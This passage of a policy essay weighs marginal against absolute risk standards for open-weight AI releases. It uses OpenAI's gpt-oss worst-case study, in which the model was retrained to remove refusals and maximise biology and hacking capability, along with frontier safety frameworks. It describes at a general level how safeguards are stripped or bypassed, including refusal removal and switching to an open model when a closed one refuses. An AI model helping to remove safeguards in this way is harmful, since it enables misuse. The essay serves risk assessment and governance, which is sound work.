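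The baseline also depends on what other developers are about to do. If another company will release an equally capable open model in four months, an open release today adds four months of risk rather than a permanent increase. This argument is sound if the forecast is accurate, but every developer can make it about every other. Suppose two developers each plan to release an open model that scores 60, when the best existing one scores 50. Each can truthfully say that its own decision makes no difference if the other goes ahead. By the formula, both models have a marginal risk of zero, yet together they raise the best available score by ten points. Assessing the two releases jointly avoids this problem, but no single developer has a reason to do so.

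### Small steps add up

The same problem can develop slowly. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a common scale, and five developers in turn each release an open model that scores three points higher than the last. A rule that no release may beat the best existing open model by more than five points would allow all five, even though together they raise the best score to 65.

On a scale with a slope of 0.1, each step multiplies a model's odds of success by about 1.35, and the five steps together multiply them by about 4.5. On a test that the original model passes half the time, the first new model would pass about 57% of the time and the fifth about 82%.

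Measurement error makes each step even easier to dismiss. The intervals on Epoch AI's general index often extend about three points either way, so each developer could reasonably report no clear difference from the previous model, even though the 15-point difference would far exceed the error.

Marginal risk as a concept is not at fault here, because the individual amounts add up exactly:

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) + (R₄ − R₃) + (R₅ − R₄) = R₅ − R₀

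R₀ is the risk before the first release and R₅ is the risk after the fifth. The total increase goes unnoticed only when each developer rounds its small increase down to zero and the next developer starts from the new, higher baseline. Comparing every release with one fixed starting point prevents this, as does setting an absolute limit. With a limit of 60, the fourth model would fail even though it scores only three points higher than the third.

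A small increase in score can add a lot of risk. If risk jumps at some unknown score, one of the five releases causes nearly all of the increase in risk, and its developer has no way to know that theirs is the one.

### OpenAI's test of its own open model

OpenAI faced this kind of decision in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss. It already knew that the larger model, in its ordinary form, did not reach the "High" level in OpenAI's safety policy. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they would otherwise have, towards creating a known threat. But anyone could retrain the model after release, so OpenAI also asked whether a capable attacker could raise it to High, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

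To answer them, OpenAI took the role of a technically skilled group of attackers that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. It trained one version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking, and removed the tendency to refuse. It did not release either version.

OpenAI used its own o3, which it had judged to be below High, as the closed baseline. For biology, it used a helpful-only version of o3 to represent access by someone who had got around the safeguards. The open baselines were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers.

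In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge but scored lower than o3 on OpenAI's other three tests. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but its leads over the others were mostly small.

| OpenAI's biology test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with the open models |
|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
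| Long-form questions about biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Clearly ahead of all three |

SecureBio ran four more tests. The retrained model averaged about the same as o3 on them, and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser. For hacking, OpenAI used only o3 as a baseline, and the extra training made little difference. The retrained model came within three points of o3 on professional-level challenges, and none of the models could complete a simulated network attack without help.

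OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after this training. OpenAI also concluded that releasing the model would not advance the capabilities of open models, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model scored close to the retrained gpt-oss. Both findings contributed to its decision to release the weights.

The second answer depended partly on timing. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main open baseline, but other developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 during the study. OpenAI added them and found that they had caught up enough that gpt-oss was not a significant advance. The estimate of marginal risk for the same gpt-oss model would have been higher with the original baseline. SecureBio finished its analysis before the two newer models came out, so its results reflect the earlier comparison.

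The answer also depended on the words "most" and "significantly". TroubleshootingBench uses unpublished laboratory procedures and errors that people learn to recognise through experience, so it is one of the more relevant tests for practical help. Even without the extra training, gpt-oss clearly outscored the other open models on it. The release may therefore have added some capability, as OpenAI acknowledged, but nobody could tell from a test score whether that addition was dangerous.

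OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training and a browser but did not do the same for the three open rivals. With equal treatment, the rivals would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss would have appeared to add less to what they could already do. The unequal treatment therefore strengthens OpenAI's conclusion, but it also means that the study underestimates what a determined attacker could already do with those rivals.

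OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review an early draft. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked highly urgent. It rejected an urgent recommendation to use more elaborate software set-ups in all the tests, which might have raised the scores. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little further gain on the rest. It also declined to drop ProtocolQA, which the reviewers thought covered real troubleshooting imperfectly, because dropping it would have left a large gap in the evidence.

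The third rejected recommendation was that OpenAI estimate what someone could achieve by using a closed model wherever it answered and an open model where it refused. OpenAI replied that this would reveal little, because closed models rarely refused its test questions, most of which were harmless substitutes. That describes the tests fairly, but the reviewers were concerned about openly malicious tasks, which closed models often refuse. The long-form threat questions were the exception among OpenAI's tests. Existing open models did about as well on them as gpt-oss, so people could already have used those models in much the same way when a closed model refused.

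*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* itself warns against relying on marginal risk alone. It says developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of open releases could gradually reach OpenAI's High level, or Critical, its top level, without any single release being a clear jump. It also expects that even small open models might reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

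### Relative clauses in current rules

Four months before the gpt-oss study, OpenAI added a clause to its main safety policy that makes its requirements partly dependent on what other developers release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause attracted criticism.

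The condition about overall risk is the most important and the hardest to check. Suppose a rival's unsafeguarded model scores 60 and OpenAI's next model scores 58. If we make the simple assumption that misusers choose the higher-scoring model, loosening OpenAI's safeguards adds no risk. But it may add some if people can combine the two models, or if the rival's model is expensive to run. A ranking alone would therefore not be enough to show that the condition is met.

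Relative reasoning also affects which risks OpenAI tracks, since one of its criteria is that a risk must be "net new". But its capability levels don't depend on rivals. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026 because, it said, the model could find unknown flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That would remain true if every other company had a similar model. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says OpenAI holds back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needs more time to meet its own safety standards.

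The relative clause may not last. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the policy (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European rules, uses a fixed baseline. A model reaches the second of its three risk tiers for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Those tools predate ChatGPT and later models, so rivals' releases can't raise the baseline, and small increases from one model to the next add up. The comparison is still relative, because it measures what a model adds, but it works much like an absolute limit. Its disadvantage is that it becomes less informative each year about what one new model changes, because a model could easily be in the second tier while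 adding nothing to what people can already download.

In 2025, Anthropic's threshold for stricter safeguards also depended on how much a model could help people, not on its rank among models. The threshold applied to models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic adopted the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached this level. It did not base that decision on whether a competitor's model could do the same.

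The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a provision for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The choice of reference determines how well such a rule handles a series of small increases in risk. If the reference stays fixed, the comparison for a fifth small increase also includes the previous four. If each approved model can become the next reference, and the rule tolerates small differences, small increases can add up to a large one while every model passes.

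### Relative standards or absolute ones?

The best argument for relative standards is that withholding a model deprives people of its benefits without improving safety if misusers already have something as good. Researchers need open weights for several kinds of safety work, and companies can run an open model without sending private data to anyone. Gpt-oss scored nearly as well as o3 on HealthBench, a test of realistic health conversations, and OpenAI argued that open models could be especially valuable in countries where cost and privacy are obstacles. If an absolute limit had prevented the release of gpt-oss while equally capable open models stayed online, people would have lost these benefits for very little protection.

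A relative standard can also make developers more honest about safety. A developer that announces a dangerous new capability has to check whether the capability is new, and one that calls its model safe because the information is "already public" has to show that people could find and use that information.

Relative standards have a serious weakness, however, because the least careful developer can set the level for everyone. Suppose one company releases a dangerous open model with no safeguards. Its rivals can then loosen their own safeguards and each correctly report a small marginal risk. The more often this happens, the less risk any later release appears to add. OpenAI's clause requires safeguards slightly stronger than the worst competitor's, which slows this process but doesn't stop it.

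A relative standard is also harder to apply than an absolute one, because a developer has to test its own model and also know what its rivals' models can do under the same conditions. In June 2025, Epoch AI found that four of the eight developers it examined had apparently published nothing about biological-risk testing, and that outsiders rarely knew how one company's model would do on another's private tests. OpenAI had to test the rival open models itself, and still lacked the resources to give them the same training as gpt-oss.

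Absolute standards need a limit, though, and any exact limit is partly arbitrary because the relationship between score and harm is unknown. They can also lead to restrictions that achieve very little once other models have passed the limit. This second objection is stronger against withholding a model than against adding safeguards, because a refusal still stops people who can't run an open model themselves, and monitoring can catch some people who try to misuse the model.

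Kapoor and colleagues don't offer marginal risk as a complete rule for release. Their method can't weigh a model's benefits against its risks or cover threats that nobody has thought of. An absolute limit is better for deciding when a model needs strong safeguards, because it doesn't change when a competitor behaves badly. A relative comparison is more useful for estimating how much protection a particular restriction, such as withholding the weights, would give. Developers that use the comparison to justify a release should also publish the total increase since a fixed date. In the example of the five releases, the last developer would report the total increase of 15 points as well as its own increase of three.
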